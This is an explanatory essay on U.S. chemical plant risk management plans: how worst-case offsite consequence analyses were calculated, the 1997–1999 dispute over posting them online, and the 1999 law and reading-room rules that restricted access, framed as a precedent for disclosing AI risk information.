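# Chemical plant worst-case scenarios and federal reading rooms as a precedent for disclosing AI risk information

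## What chemical plants had to report and how worst cases were calculated

Since 1999, companies in the United States that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals have had to file a risk management plan (RMP) with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One part of the plan, the offsite consequence analysis (OCA), estimates how far a hypothetical release would travel and how many people live within that distance. EPA intended to publish these estimates online, but security agencies objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets, and in August 1999 Congress restricted access to them. A government rule issued in August 2000 made them available in federal reading rooms, supervised rooms in government buildings where visitors may read the estimates and take notes but may not copy them mechanically.

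The arrangement is an example of partial disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of the same information or get it under different conditions. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty. Test results and known weaknesses help outsiders judge whether a developer is being careful, but some of the same details could help someone do harm. Whether the chemical case is a useful model depends a good deal on what the plants reported.

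### From Bhopal to the Clean Air Act

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000), a study Congress ordered, reports that the gas killed more than 3,000 people and injured more than 100,000. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), a notice EPA and the Department of Justice issued nine days later, puts the number of injured in the hundreds of thousands. Less than a month before Bhopal, a propane fire and a series of explosions at a storage terminal in Mexico City had killed 500 people. In 1985, a release from a plant in West Virginia put 134 nearby residents in the hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*, a background report for members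 of Congress, traces the federal accident laws of 1986 and 1990 to alarm over Bhopal.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 called on communities to form local emergency planning committees (LEPCs). These committees write the local plan for a chemical emergency and receive a yearly inventory of hazardous chemicals from each plant in their area. By 2000 there were about 3,200 LEPCs, and some 560,000 facilities had to report to them. Any resident could ask to see an inventory, but EPA counted only about 3,500 requests a year nationwide, roughly one per committee.

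The same law created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which requires plants to report each year how much they release or transfer of each of about 650 toxic chemicals. These reports went into a national database that EPA first published in 1989. Newspapers wrote about the biggest local emitters, environmental groups issued their own reports, and reported emissions fell afterwards. EPA officials designing the next programme therefore had two precedents, a national database that the public used and paper files that it had to request from a local committee and ignored.

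The 1986 law did not require plants to prevent accidents, and serious releases continued. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act. One provision directed the Department of Labor to protect workers, and its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a process safety standard in 1992 that covers written operating procedures, training, maintenance and systematic analysis of hazards. Another provision, section 112(r), dealt with people outside the plants. It gave anyone handling extremely hazardous substances a general duty to do so safely. It also required EPA to list at least 100 of the most dangerous substances, and plants holding more than a threshold amount of a listed substance to prepare plans that included an evaluation of worst-case releases. The section also required that these plans be available to the public.

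EPA issued its list of 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances in 1994. The threshold was between 500 and 20,000 pounds for toxic substances, depending on the chemical, and 10,000 pounds for every flammable substance. EPA's rule on the plans, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), followed in June 1996. Plants had to file their plans by 21 June 1999 and update them at least every five years.

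### Why EPA relied on publicity

EPA could have used section 112(r) to tell plants in detail what equipment to install or how much of a chemical to keep, but it mostly chose not to. Refineries, waterworks and cold stores may all come under the rule, and their equipment has little in common, so EPA required procedures, training and maintenance and left the details to the plants. For the more complex processes, it adopted OSHA's standard almost word for word so that plants would not have to run two safety programmes. Some commenters wanted EPA to make owners study inherently safer technology, which means redesigning a process so that there is less danger to control. EPA refused, saying this would bring no significant additional benefit.

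For many plants already under OSHA's standard, the consequence analysis and the public plan were perhaps the only significant new duties. In the preamble to the 1996 rule, EPA wrote that regulatory requirements "by themselves, will not guarantee safety", and that information about local hazards should lead officials and residents to work with industry on prevention. A manager who has to tell the neighbours how many of them a release from the largest tank could reach has a reason to reduce that number, for example by storing less or enclosing the tank. Residents could look up similar plants elsewhere in the country and, if the local one stored twice as much, ask why.

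When EPA estimated the cost of the rule, it assumed that plants already complying with OSHA's standard would spend more on training, maintenance and oversight, partly because it expected public scrutiny to push them to do so. It put the rule's yearly cost at $72 million for private companies and $13 million for state and local governments, but said it could not quantify the benefits of making the information public. In 1996, the case for publicity rested on experience with TRI and a plausible argument, because no one had yet published worst-case estimates for a whole country's chemical plants and observed the effects.

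EPA at first preferred to have local emergency planning committees (LEPCs) pass information between plants and residents. Many commenters objected that some committees did not function and that a committee was no substitute for public participation. EPA then dropped the idea of a prescribed procedure and, by its own later account, decided to make all the plan information available to everyone at once.

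### What a plan contained

Each plan has nine sections. Section 1 identifies the plant, its chemicals and their quantities, and comes with an executive summary, the only part a plant must write in prose. The summary must briefly describe the worst case, though plants have wide latitude in how much detail they give. Sections 2 to 5 are the OCA. They give a worst-case scenario and a milder "alternative" scenario for toxic substances, and the same two for flammable ones. Section 6 is a five-year history of serious accidents, with the chemical, the amount released, the injuries, the initiating cause and the changes the plant made afterwards. Sections 7 and 8 describe the accident prevention programme, and section 9 describes the emergency response arrangements.

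Each process falls into one of three tiers, which determines how much prevention work the plant must do. Program 1, the least demanding, covers processes whose worst case would not reach the public and which have caused no offsite harm in the past five years. Program 3, the most demanding, covers processes under OSHA's standard and those in nine industries with poor accident records, including refineries and pulp mills. Program 2 covers the rest. Every plant must calculate a worst case, whatever tier its processes fall into.

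Apart from the summary, the form consists almost entirely of tick-boxes, yes-or-no answers and numbers. EPA chose this format for two reasons. Its first proposal, in 1993, would have had plants describe every major hazard of every process, its consequences and the steps taken against it, which EPA estimated would take a thousand pages or more for a large and complex plant. Also, when plants in the Kanawha Valley of West Virginia had earlier published accident scenarios in whatever form they liked, readers often could not tell how a plant had calculated its distances. Standard fields let an official or a resident check a plant's arithmetic against EPA's own tables.

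In its plan, a plant ticks the types of safety device it uses but need not say where they are or how many it has. The plan also leaves out the site layout, tank locations, security arrangements and staffing schedule.

Companies sent the great majority of plans to EPA electronically, with each answer in a fixed field, so it took little extra work to compile a database with a row for each plant and a column for each question. Anyone with the file could list all the plants in a county that held chlorine, or compare the stocks of two hundred waterworks. EPA advertised that states, trade associations and campaigners could download the data and make their own comparisons. Sorting all the plants in the country by the number of people within reach of each one would be as easy as sorting them by postcode.

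### How a plant worked out its worst case

The rule fixes most of the inputs, so different plants' results are roughly comparable. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a plant keeps 300,000 pounds of a toxic gas, liquefied under pressure, in several tanks.

For its worst case, a plant assumes the release of the largest amount it holds in a single vessel or pipe. EPA had first proposed that a plant assume the instant loss of everything in the process, but hundreds of commenters replied that this was physically impossible in a complex system. The amount takes into account written limits on filling. If the largest tank could hold 120,000 pounds but a standing procedure caps it at 90,000, the plant uses 90,000, and it breaks the rule if it ignores its own cap. If a smaller vessel could send gas farther offsite because it is hotter, under higher pressure or nearer to the boundary, the plant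 must report that vessel instead.

In the worst-case scenario for a toxic gas, the plant assumes that the whole quantity escapes in ten minutes, so 90,000 pounds would escape at 9,000 pounds a minute. EPA took the ten-minute figure from a 1987 federal guide for emergency planners and judged it more realistic than an instantaneous release. For a toxic liquid, the plant assumes that the whole quantity spills at once, spreads into a pool one centimetre deep and evaporates. For a flammable substance, it assumes that the full amount turns to vapour and explodes.

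In calculating its worst case, a plant may assume that passive barriers such as dikes and enclosures reduce the release, provided they would survive whatever broke the tank. It may not assume the same of equipment that needs power, moving parts or an operator. EPA pointed to past explosions that had destroyed the pipes feeding the fire hoses.

The worst-case calculation assumes a wind of only 1.5 metres per second (a little over three miles an hour) and air in the most stable of the standard atmospheric classes, which means that it mixes very little. The chemical cloud therefore stays concentrated for longer and reaches farther than it would in a breeze. A plant may assume less extreme conditions only if local records show that the air was never this calm in the previous three years.

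The calculation stops at an endpoint, which EPA set for each toxic substance as the concentration in the air below which a person could be exposed for a short time without serious irreversible injury. For explosions, the endpoint is a pressure wave of one pound per square inch. With these inputs, the plant uses EPA's reference tables or a recognised computer model to find the distance at which the cloud has thinned to the endpoint. Suppose this distance is five miles for the invented plant.

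The plant draws a circle around the point of release, with the distance to the endpoint as its radius. The area inside is the vulnerable zone. The plant then estimates the number of residents in the zone to two significant figures, usually from census data. It also notes whether the circle contains schools, hospitals, prisons, parks or large workplaces, but it does not count the people in them, so the total leaves out commuters and visitors. The invented plant reports a distance of five miles and a population of 20,000.

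The alternative scenario uses the same geometry as the worst case but less severe assumptions, most of which the plant chooses. EPA originally called these "more likely" scenarios but dropped the phrase because it seemed to suggest that such accidents were certain to occur.

| | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity released | The most in any one vessel or pipe | Whatever the chosen accident would release, such as a split hose or a leaking valve |
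| Passive barriers | Count if they would survive the event | Count if they would survive the event |
| Powered or operated safeguards | Assumed to fail | May count as working |
| Weather | Almost still, very stable air | Typical for the site |
| Number required (Programs 2 and 3) | One for toxics and one for flammables, plus others that would reach different people | One for each toxic substance and one for all flammables |

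A plant's worst-case and alternative scenarios can differ widely, as EPA's sample plan for an imaginary paper mill shows. In the worst case, 180,000 pounds of chlorine escape, and the circle around the mill extends 10.6 miles and contains about 157,000 residents. In the alternative scenario, a pipe leaks 310 pounds of chlorine before emergency systems shut it off, and the circle extends 1.8 miles and contains 3,930 residents, about one-fortieth as many.

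### What the population figure measures

The figure of 20,000 people counts everyone who lives close enough that the cloud could reach them at or above the endpoint if the wind blew their way. It is not a forecast of casualties. In a toxic gas release, the cloud forms a long, narrow plume, so most of the circle stays clear.

If the 20,000 residents of the invented plant's circle live evenly spread, and the plume covers a wedge of 20 degrees out of the full 360, the number of people under it is

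20,000 × 20/360 ≈ 1,100.

That is one-eighteenth of the reported figure. Real populations are not spread evenly, which makes the reported figure even harder to interpret. Suppose 15,000 of the same residents lived in a town that fits inside a single 20-degree wedge, and the other 5,000 were spread evenly over the rest of the circle. A plume over the town would then cover 15,000 people, and a plume of the same width that missed the town would cover about 300. The plan reports 20,000 in all of these cases.

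The 1,100 is not an estimate of deaths either. The endpoint is well below a fatal concentration, so people near the outer edge of the plume would face much less danger than people close to the tank. The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in place, fully exposed, long enough to be harmed, but in a real emergency many would leave or go indoors and shut the windows. Unlike a plume, a blast travels in all directions, so everyone in the circle might feel it. The endpoint for explosions is still cautious, because one pound per square inch is, according to EPA, far below the pressure that would kill.

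The distance is a rough estimate. EPA thought the results probably overstated real consequences, because the prescribed weather is extremely rare and modelers tend to be cautious where the physics is uncertain. An error in distance also produces a larger error in the number of people, because the area of a circle rises with the square of its radius. At an even population density, a model that gave ten miles instead of five would raise the count from 20,000 residents to 80,000. Plants could choose among models, and EPA warned that two similar plants might get very different results.

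Risk usually combines how bad an event would be with how probable it is, but the OCA measures only how bad it would be. In effect, it treats a worst case as equally likely at every plant, which EPA knew was untrue but accepted to keep the comparison simple. Leaving out probability can reverse a ranking, as two more invented plants show. One has 20,000 people in its circle and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a worst-case release in any year. The other has 200,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance. The second plant looks ten times worse by the reported figure, but multiplying people by probability makes the first a hundred times worse (20 against 0.2).

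The probability of a worst case is hard to estimate because such accidents are so rare. Severe accidents usually require several things to go wrong together, but sometimes they do. At Bhopal, four safety systems, any one of which would have prevented the disaster, were already out of action, and a fifth did not work properly. The accident histories in the first round of plans recorded 33 deaths in about five years, all of them onsite, which is more reassuring about the risk to the public than about the risk to workers.

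A resident could still use the figure to learn whether a plant's worst-case release could reach their home, and how the plant's potential for harm compared with that of other plants handling the same chemical. To judge the actual danger, the resident also needed the prevention and accident sections.

### Why 15,000 plants filed

In 1996 EPA expected the rule to cover about 66,100 facilities, but by April 2000 about 15,000 had filed. Propane users accounted for much of the difference. The propane threshold of 10,000 pounds, about 2,300 gallons, covered many sites that were not chemical plants. One speaker at a U.S. House hearing complained that the rule would have covered the average family farm, greenhouse or restaurant that used the fuel.

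After the propane industry's trade association challenged the rule in court, a federal appeals court suspended it for propane on 27 April 1999, eight weeks before the deadline. According to EPA (2000), the agency suspended the rule a month later for any process with no more than 67,000 pounds of hydrocarbon fuel, and proposed to make that exemption permanent. It estimated that the exemption would cut the number of regulated facilities from 69,485 to 50,300. EPA did not want to go further. According to EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules*, Timothy Fields, an EPA assistant administrator, had told a Senate subcommittee in March that industrial users, fuel retailers and distributors still posed a serious risk to their neighbours.

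The August 1999 law that restricted access to the OCA also removed flammable fuels from the programme, in any quantity, wherever a facility burned them as fuel or sold them at retail. According to EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act Overview*, the programme still covered fuels that a plant used as a raw material or that a wholesaler held for sale. Some fuel users had already filed plans by then. EPA found 1,966 plans that listed a substance commonly used as fuel, and intended to write to those facilities to say they might be able to withdraw or amend their plans.

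The fuel exclusion does not explain the whole shortfall. In 1996, EPA expected 66,100 facilities and placed about 25,500 of them in Program 3. All of those were already under OSHA's standard for at least one listed substance. Because the fuel exclusion closely follows exemptions that OSHA already allowed, it should have left nearly all of them in the programme. Yet only 15,000 plans of every kind had arrived, some of them from waterworks and other Program 2 sites, so more than 10,000 facilities remain unexplained. EPA may have estimated too high. Some plants may have cut their stocks below the threshold to escape the rule, which would count as a success for the rule, and others may have failed to file.

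## The dispute over internet posting, 1996 to 1999

The Clean Air Act required EPA to make the plans public but did not specify how. EPA consulted an advisory subcommittee on accident prevention, whose members included a DuPont safety specialist, the chair of a Colorado emergency planning committee and the president of the National Safety Council. EPA testified to Congress in May 1999 that most members had recommended putting the plans on the internet, and that it had developed the system they recommended.

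A workgroup on electronic filing, which reported in June 1997, had divided over internet posting. MapCruzin (1999), a website run by a right-to-know campaigner, reproduces some members' case for unlimited access. They wanted residents to compare a local plant with similar plants in other states, and researchers to study prevention across the country. They also argued that the possibility of terrorism did not outweigh the public's right to the plans. People advising EPA were therefore already debating the security objection six months before the FBI heard of the posting proposal.

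### How EPA gave up its plan

EPA invited FBI staff to a meeting on 14 December 1997. Robert Burnham, who headed the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told a Senate subcommittee in March 1999 that the bureau first learned at this meeting that EPA meant to post the worst-case scenarios online (Burnham 1999, *Potential Effects of Electronic Dissemination of Chemical "Worst Case Scenarios" Data*). The FBI alerted other law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and its talks with EPA went on through most of 1998.

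EPA was slow to yield. In March 1998 James Makris, who ran its chemical emergency office, told a lawyers' meeting that, the last time he checked, EPA "didn't need the security agencies' approval to make decisions". His remark appears in the Federalist Society's *EPA Takes "Right to Know" to an Extreme* (1999), an article by an officer of a steel manufacturers' association. By August the International Association of Fire Chiefs had written to EPA's head to oppose the plan. In September Thomas Bliley, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House Commerce Committee, asked the FBI's director for the bureau's opinion, as Government Executive's *FBI input sought in debate over EPA Web project* (1998) reported.

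The transcript of a February 1999 hearing, the House Committee on Commerce's *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios* (1999), includes the FBI's reply to Bliley, dated 9 October 1998. EPA had offered to keep everything online but add "speed bumps" to slow users down. John Collingwood, an assistant director of the FBI, wrote that the bureau and the intelligence agencies thought these would not protect the information. He set out an alternative on which the FBI and EPA had been working:

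- EPA would post the plans without the OCA.
- State and local agencies would see everything, for the whole country, on a closed computer system.
- Researchers and environmental groups would get a compact disc with all the figures but no names or addresses of plants.

In November EPA gave way and told Bliley in a letter that it would keep the worst-case data off the internet and supply it to state and local agencies and libraries through a secure computer system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won't Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*. EPA added that terrorists might attack chemical plants even without the data online.

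### Why one request could undo the decision

EPA had decided only what to put on its own website. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Route Fifty's *EPA faces Web impasse* reported that Thomas Susman, an attorney, told a Senate subcommittee in March 1999 that none did. The plans were neither classified nor confidential business information.

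In 1996 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act to cover electronic records, so an agency could no longer refuse a request because the record was a computer file. Lawyers at EPA and the Department of Justice advised that EPA would have to release the complete plans, probably in electronic form, since most plants would file them that way. A requester who had the file could post it online, and environmental groups had told EPA they would do so if it did not publish everything itself.

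The electronic format made a great difference because the first successful requester would have had a finished database. Few campaigners could have scanned or retyped the plans from paper. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that a full set might run to a million printed pages, and that sending one to every depository library (a library that holds federal publications for the public) could cost more than $20 million.

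Brett Burdick, a Virginia emergency official who opposed posting, told the House hearing that freedom-of-information requests were a good alternative to the internet. He said a requester has to give a return address, which might deter a criminal. But if the first requester posted the information online, anyone could then read it anonymously. Robert Blitzer, who had run domestic terrorism work at the FBI until November 1998, warned the same hearing that posting by private parties would undo everything the agencies had agreed.

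Bliley had been pressing this point since January, according to Government Executive's *EPA data faces terrorist threats and FOIA requests* (1999). The plans were due on 21 June 1999, and from that day EPA would have records to release.

### How much a database would help an attacker

The FBI objected to a national database that anyone could search, not to residents knowing about nearby plants. Blitzer explained that under EPA's original plan, a user anywhere in the world could have searched by postcode, county or chemical, and EPA would have kept no record of the search. An attacker could have picked a city and then looked for the plant with the most people around it. In February 1999 Burnham told the House that the FBI wanted the worst-case data to go to state and local agencies over a secure system, with each affected community deciding how to pass it on.

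Burnham conceded to the Senate that the worst-case data alone would not be enough to carry out an attack, but argued that it would help when combined with the bomb-making and surveillance guides already online. The plans omitted tank locations and security arrangements, as several Democrats pointed out at the House hearing, so an attacker would have had to find those elsewhere. The FBI's case therefore rested on the claim that the data would help an attacker choose a target.

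Burnham's main example only partly fits that case. In 1997 the FBI arrested four members of the Ku Klux Klan who had planned to bomb a hydrogen sulphide tank at a refinery near Dallas, as a diversion from an armoured car robbery. On a surveillance tape, two of them discussed the hundreds of residents who might die and accepted that children could be among them. The plot is good evidence that some criminals would attack a chemical plant and tolerate mass deaths. But as Burnham acknowledged, the plotters found the refinery without the internet.

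Collingwood also misread the figures. He described the population in a plant's circle as the number of potential casualties, although a toxic plume would cover only a small part of the circle. James Monihan of the National Volunteer Fire Council went further and wrote that the analyses explained how to trigger a release, which they did not. Some supporters of disclosure made a mistake similar to Collingwood's and called the population figure an estimate of deaths and injuries. Sorting plants by this figure would have given an attacker a list of large chemical stocks near large populations, which is much less than a casualty forecast but still a useful place to start.

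Opponents of posting had only one estimate of the added risk. It came from a security contractor, Aegis Research, and held that putting the data online would make a terrorist attack on a plant seven times as likely. Ron Klink, a Pennsylvania Democrat, told the hearing that the study had taken a month and had only one real terrorist incident at a chemical plant for its baseline. Another case in the study was an insurance fraud by the owner of worthless chemicals in Virginia. Klink also complained that the study had used military criteria to decide which information an attacker would want. A sevenfold increase is informative only if the baseline is sound, and one incident is not enough to tell whether the yearly chance of an attack somewhere in the country was closer to one in a thousand or one in ten. In the first case, posting would raise the chance to seven in a thousand. In the second,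 it would make an attack likely within a couple of years.

Klink's staff had found no evidence of terrorists attacking chemical plants anywhere in the world. Gene Green, a Texas Democrat, counted two deliberate attacks on facilities since the 1990 law, compared with more than a million accidents. Blitzer answered that the FBI had received little or no warning of the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City bombings, so the lack of known plots proved little. That is true, but the same argument applies to almost any target. Attacks before 1999 also could not show the effect of a national database, because none had ever existed.

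A 1987 California law already required public accident plans. The Environmental Health Coalition, a San Diego group, reported that it had reviewed local plans since 1990 and knew of no misuse. It credited the programme with changes to equipment, procedures and training at plants. This record is encouraging about local disclosure, but it covers only one county, and the FBI was worried about nationwide searches.

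Supporters of posting argued that much of the information was public anyway. Members of EPA's workgroup had pointed out that anyone could estimate a plant's circle from its chemical inventory, EPA's guidance and mapping software. Klink observed that a driver on Interstate 95 could see most of the chemical plants near Wilmington, Delaware. In his written testimony, Monihan had called that cluster a potential terrorist's dream, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, noted that the committee would now post the testimony on its own website.

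The FBI answered that a database would do this work for every plant at once. That is a fair answer to the point about Interstate 95, but it also counts against the compromise of November 1998, because EPA still intended to post each plant's name, address, chemicals and quantities, and the government gave away a program for calculating the distances. With census data and some programming, a determined person could have produced a rough version of the missing ranking, though more slowly and less accurately than with the OCA.

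### Whether secrecy would make plants less safe

On 9 February 1999 six organisations wrote to Bliley to oppose any new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. They included the American Association of Law Libraries, a newspaper editors' association, the American Civil Liberties Union and OMB Watch, a group that monitored the federal budget office. They argued that residents needed to compare plants to judge how safe their local plant was, and that the government should not limit the right of access to information based on the medium. Rick Blum of OMB Watch also told Route Fifty that officials were restricting public, unclassified information using criteria that were not in any law.

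Timothy Gablehouse, the Colorado planner on EPA's subcommittee, told the House that his committee in Jefferson County had to sue a business for information while considering the risks to a proposed school near an industrial area. The business could not describe the danger it posed or train its own staff properly. Committee members, many of them volunteers, worked out the possible accidents from government information on the internet. This example shows why limiting access to "officials" would have made little sense where ordinary residents did the planning. It is weaker evidence for posting every plant's worst case, since the committee mainly needed to understand the chemicals at one site.

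Gablehouse accepted EPA's November 1998 decision because the full data would still be available at the state and local level. But he expected other people to post guesses online in place of the missing data, some of them inflammatory, and his committee to waste time correcting them.

The workgroup members who favoured full access argued, more fundamentally, that the danger came from the chemicals and that publicity would push companies to keep less of them. A smaller tank threatens fewer people whether an accident or a bomb causes the release. EPA had refused to make owners study safer designs and had relied on publicity instead, so limiting publicity would weaken the main pressure on companies to redesign.

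The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked this reasoning in *The Clean Air Act's Federal Terrorist Assistance Program*. It quoted a National Environmental Trust witness who had conceded that internet publicity would amplify the existing risk. It also compared the policy to making airlines publish every way to bring down an aircraft, and pointed out that the chemicals were used to make medicines and keep swimming pools clean. The comparison is poor, because the plans did not explain how to cause a release and a plant can often cut its stocks without closing. A more serious problem for supporters of publicity, which the institute did not raise, was that redesigning plants would take years, while an attacker could use the database on its first day online.

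Some supporters of disclosure thought that terrorism was a pretext. Klink suggested that the alarm might be one more attempt by the chemical industry to avoid telling people about its risks. MapCruzin quoted a vice-president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who had warned that "extreme environmentalists" and more disclosure would create fear and allow sabotage. Companies did have other reasons to dislike a national ranking, and the steel officer writing for the Federalist Society complained about the loss of manufacturing secrets as well as about terrorism. But the FBI and the fire chiefs had no such commercial interests, and a company's warning could be correct whatever its motive.

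### What the parties would accept

Bliley said throughout that communities should have the information, but not through the internet. He argued that a single attack could be so deadly that Congress could not ignore even a small increase in risk. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, accepted that terrorists might use the plans but thought the benefit to communities was far larger. Bliley's reasoning also applies to accidents, because a small increase in the chance of another Bhopal would be just as hard to ignore. Neither he nor DeGette had an estimate of how many accidents publicity would prevent.

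Supporters of disclosure did have figures for accidents in general. Klink spoke of 300 to 400 deaths a year, and four senators later cited an average of 256 a year. The accident histories in the plans recorded far fewer deaths, so most of these probably happened outside the plants and processes the plans covered.

Fire chiefs wanted the worst-case scenarios for their own planning, but they also feared being first on the scene of an attack. John Eversole of the International Association of Fire Chiefs proposed that local emergency planning committees (LEPCs) decide what to release in their own areas, and asked Congress for a narrow change to the freedom-of-information rules. Monihan's volunteer firefighters wanted EPA to release plans one site at a time, to people in the affected community. Both proposals would have helped a resident worried about a local plant but would not have let that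 resident find out whether similar plants elsewhere stored smaller amounts of chemicals.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted only local emergency planners to have the data. It pointed to New Jersey, which gave worst-case information to planners and closely monitored other requests. It also cited a survey it had commissioned, in which 65 percent of respondents preferred to get such information from state or local sources. But that preference didn't mean they wanted no access, and some local emergency planning committees barely functioned. The institute's sharpest criticism was that limits on paper copies would fail because campaigners could pool their requests. With a limit of 50 plants per person, 300 volunteers could collect the plans of 15,000 plants. They would still have had to type in the results, so paper would have delayed a determined group but not stopped it.

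### From propane relief to a disclosure law

Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma introduced S. 880, the bill that became the 1999 Act, to exempt propane users and sellers from the risk management programme. It did not originally address the internet. On 7 May 1999 the Clinton administration sent Congress its own proposal on worst-case data, which Bliley introduced in the House at the administration's request. Four days later the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works added the proposal to Inhofe's bill and approved the amended bill 12 to 6. According to the Congressional Record (1999), the committee's chairman, John Chafee, later told the Senate that members had received the text little more than a day before that meeting. The administration was in a hurry because of the June deadline.

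The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) describes the combined bill, which would have permanently exempted the OCA from the Freedom of Information Act. People could have requested paper copies, up to a limit set by EPA. They could also have read, but not copied, every plan in the country at places such as depository libraries, an early form of the federal reading room. An official who knowingly released more than the rules allowed could have gone to prison for up to a year.

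Four Democrats, Frank Lautenberg, Barbara Boxer, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Joseph Lieberman, wrote a dissent. They accepted that some limits might be reasonable, but feared that a local safety official could go to jail for publishing a comparison of local plants with others across the country. EPA would have defined the offence in guidance, with no public comment and no court review. The senators also thought the bill left unclear whether ordinary and volunteer firefighters would have access to the data, and they wanted independent researchers to be able to analyse it and publish their findings. Their main objection was that the bill did little to reduce the plants' vulnerability and, by limiting publicity, removed a reason to make them safer.

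Lautenberg then helped negotiate a replacement, which the Senate passed without a recorded vote on 23 June, two days after the plans fell due. The new bill met several of the dissenters' objections. It replaced prison terms with fines and required the government to take public comment on its rules. Emergency volunteers and approved researchers gained access, though the researchers could not pass on the data itself. The exemption would lapse after a year if the government had not issued the rules, and after six years in any case. The bill addressed plant safety only through voluntary standards and a study.

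Members of the House negotiated further changes that required most plants to hold a public meeting about their worst cases and told the Attorney General to study security at the plants. Representative Roy Blunt said that by the time the House took up the bill on the night of 21 July, EPA had already received freedom-of-information requests for the plans and could not lawfully refuse them. The House passed its version that night, again without a recorded vote. According to EHS Today's *House Passes Chemical Disaster Information Limits*, the Chemical Manufacturers Association was pleased with the bill, while labour and environmental groups opposed it and called for full disclosure.

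The bill's supporters disagreed about what officials could still say. Inhofe had told the Senate that officials could discuss worst cases in general terms, such as the overall picture in a state, but could not release details that would identify a plant unless the new rules allowed it. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped revise the bill in the House, said officials could summarise the information and discuss it with constituents, because the only concern was a searchable national database. He regretted that a local official could still face a criminal fine for emailing a resident the worst-case scenario for a plant in their neighbourhood.

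The bill became law on 5 August 1999 as the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Its exemption covered plans that EPA already held, so the agency could refuse the requests it had received since June.

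## What the 1999 law restricted and for whom

For one year from 5 August 1999, Congress barred EPA from releasing OCA information, or any ranking of plants made from it, under the Freedom of Information Act. In the law, "OCA information" means only sections 2 to 5 of a plan as the plant filed it, and any electronic database that EPA made from those sections.

The bar would lapse after the first year, along with a ban on disclosure by officials, unless the President had by then issued rules on distributing the information. The security agencies therefore had a reason to want the rules on time. EPA and the Department of Justice published them on 4 August 2000, one day before the deadline. The bar then had no end date, because the House had replaced the Senate's six-year expiry date with a duty to review the rules.

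The rules had to minimise the likelihood of accidents and of harm to public health, as well as the added risk of crime from posting the information online. According to the Congressional Record for 2 August 1999, Lautenberg told the Senate that reducing crime was not the Act's main aim and that the Act did not necessarily rule out electronic publication in future. But the Act left the balance between these aims to "the opinion of the President", so Lautenberg's view did not bind the agencies.

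### What officials could say but not show

Two provisions of the Act seem to conflict. One forbids officials to disclose OCA information to the public "in any form". The other limits the Act's restrictions to information in the form of a filed plan or EPA's database. Inhofe's strict view of what officials could say fits the first provision better, and Dingell's looser view fits the second.

EPA took a position close to Dingell's. It explained in its published answers to common questions about the Act that officials could not show or hand out copies of sections 2 to 5, but could convey the same facts in speech or writing if they did not reproduce the format. The August 2000 rule, still in force as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), uses a separate term for these facts, "OCA data elements", and confirms that officials who convey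 them commit no offence.

Suppose the invented plant with a five-mile circle and 20,000 residents is in a fire chief's district. The chief may tell a public meeting that a worst-case release could travel five miles and that about 20,000 people live within that distance, but may not project the page of the plan that contains those two numbers. The chief also may not read out a list, drawn from the filed plans, ranking all the plants in the state by the population around them.

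The first two cases have different outcomes because anyone with enough copies of the standard form could easily turn them into a database, while remarks at a meeting are much harder to compile. Some commenters on the proposed rule objected that the danger lay in the content, not the format. They were right about a single plant, because an attacker who already had that plant in mind would learn as much from the chief's remarks as from the form. The distinction makes sense only as a way to slow down anyone assembling a national list.

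EPA and the Department of Justice never made it very clear how different the format had to be. The proposed rule had allowed any format that did not "replicate" the plan, but the agencies dropped that word from the final version because it implied that an official could make minor changes to the form and then release it. They declined to list acceptable formats and offered to work through examples with local officials. A speech was clearly allowed and a photocopy was not, but a county could not have been sure whether it was allowed to post a table of fifty plants on its website.

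The ban on rankings covered only statewide or national rankings that named plants and were based on OCA information. A county official could work out which local plants posed the greatest danger and publish the result. The official could also compare them with plants elsewhere and discuss the findings in public, which partly met the four dissenting senators' objection. An official who obtained the same or similar figures from another source, for example by calculating the circles from chemical inventories, could rank every plant in the state.

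### Who could read what

The Act's restrictions apply only to "covered persons", who include federal, state and local officials, their contractors, approved researchers, and volunteers with emergency duties, such as members of a volunteer fire department or a local emergency planning committee (LEPC). Private citizens and newspapers are not covered. The Act could limit their access to filed plans, but nothing in it prevented them from publishing a plan they had obtained.

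| Reader | What the Act promised | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Any member of the public | Access to paper copies for plants anywhere in the country | A "limited number" of plants, to be set by the rules |
| The public, until the rules came out | An interim version of the data | No plant names or locations |
| Users of a read-only database | A central federal database open to the public | No means of making an electronic or mechanical copy |
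| State and local officials | Plants in their own state, and others on request to EPA | Official use only |
| Qualified researchers | The data with plant names | No passing on or posting of any portion |

The Act promised the public access to paper copies but did not make clear whether readers could keep them. Four leaders of the House Commerce Committee and its health subcommittee wrote in a joint statement, printed in the Congressional Record, that any member of the public could "obtain" a limited number of copies. The agencies later decided that "access" meant reading only. They also concluded that, because the Act gave access to "any member of the public", they could limit each individual's access but not each organisation's. Campaigners could therefore still pool their requests, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute had pointed out, but they would have to copy the figures by hand.

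The fire chiefs and volunteer firefighters had wanted local control over the information, but Congress sided with the public on this point and forbade any geographical restriction on which plants a person may ask about.

The interim version was of little use to a resident worried about a local plant. In the autumn of 1999, a reader could learn that a plant had 20,000 people in its circle, but not which plant it was or which state it was in. The interim version was more useful for studying national patterns, such as how much worst-case distances varied for the same chemical.

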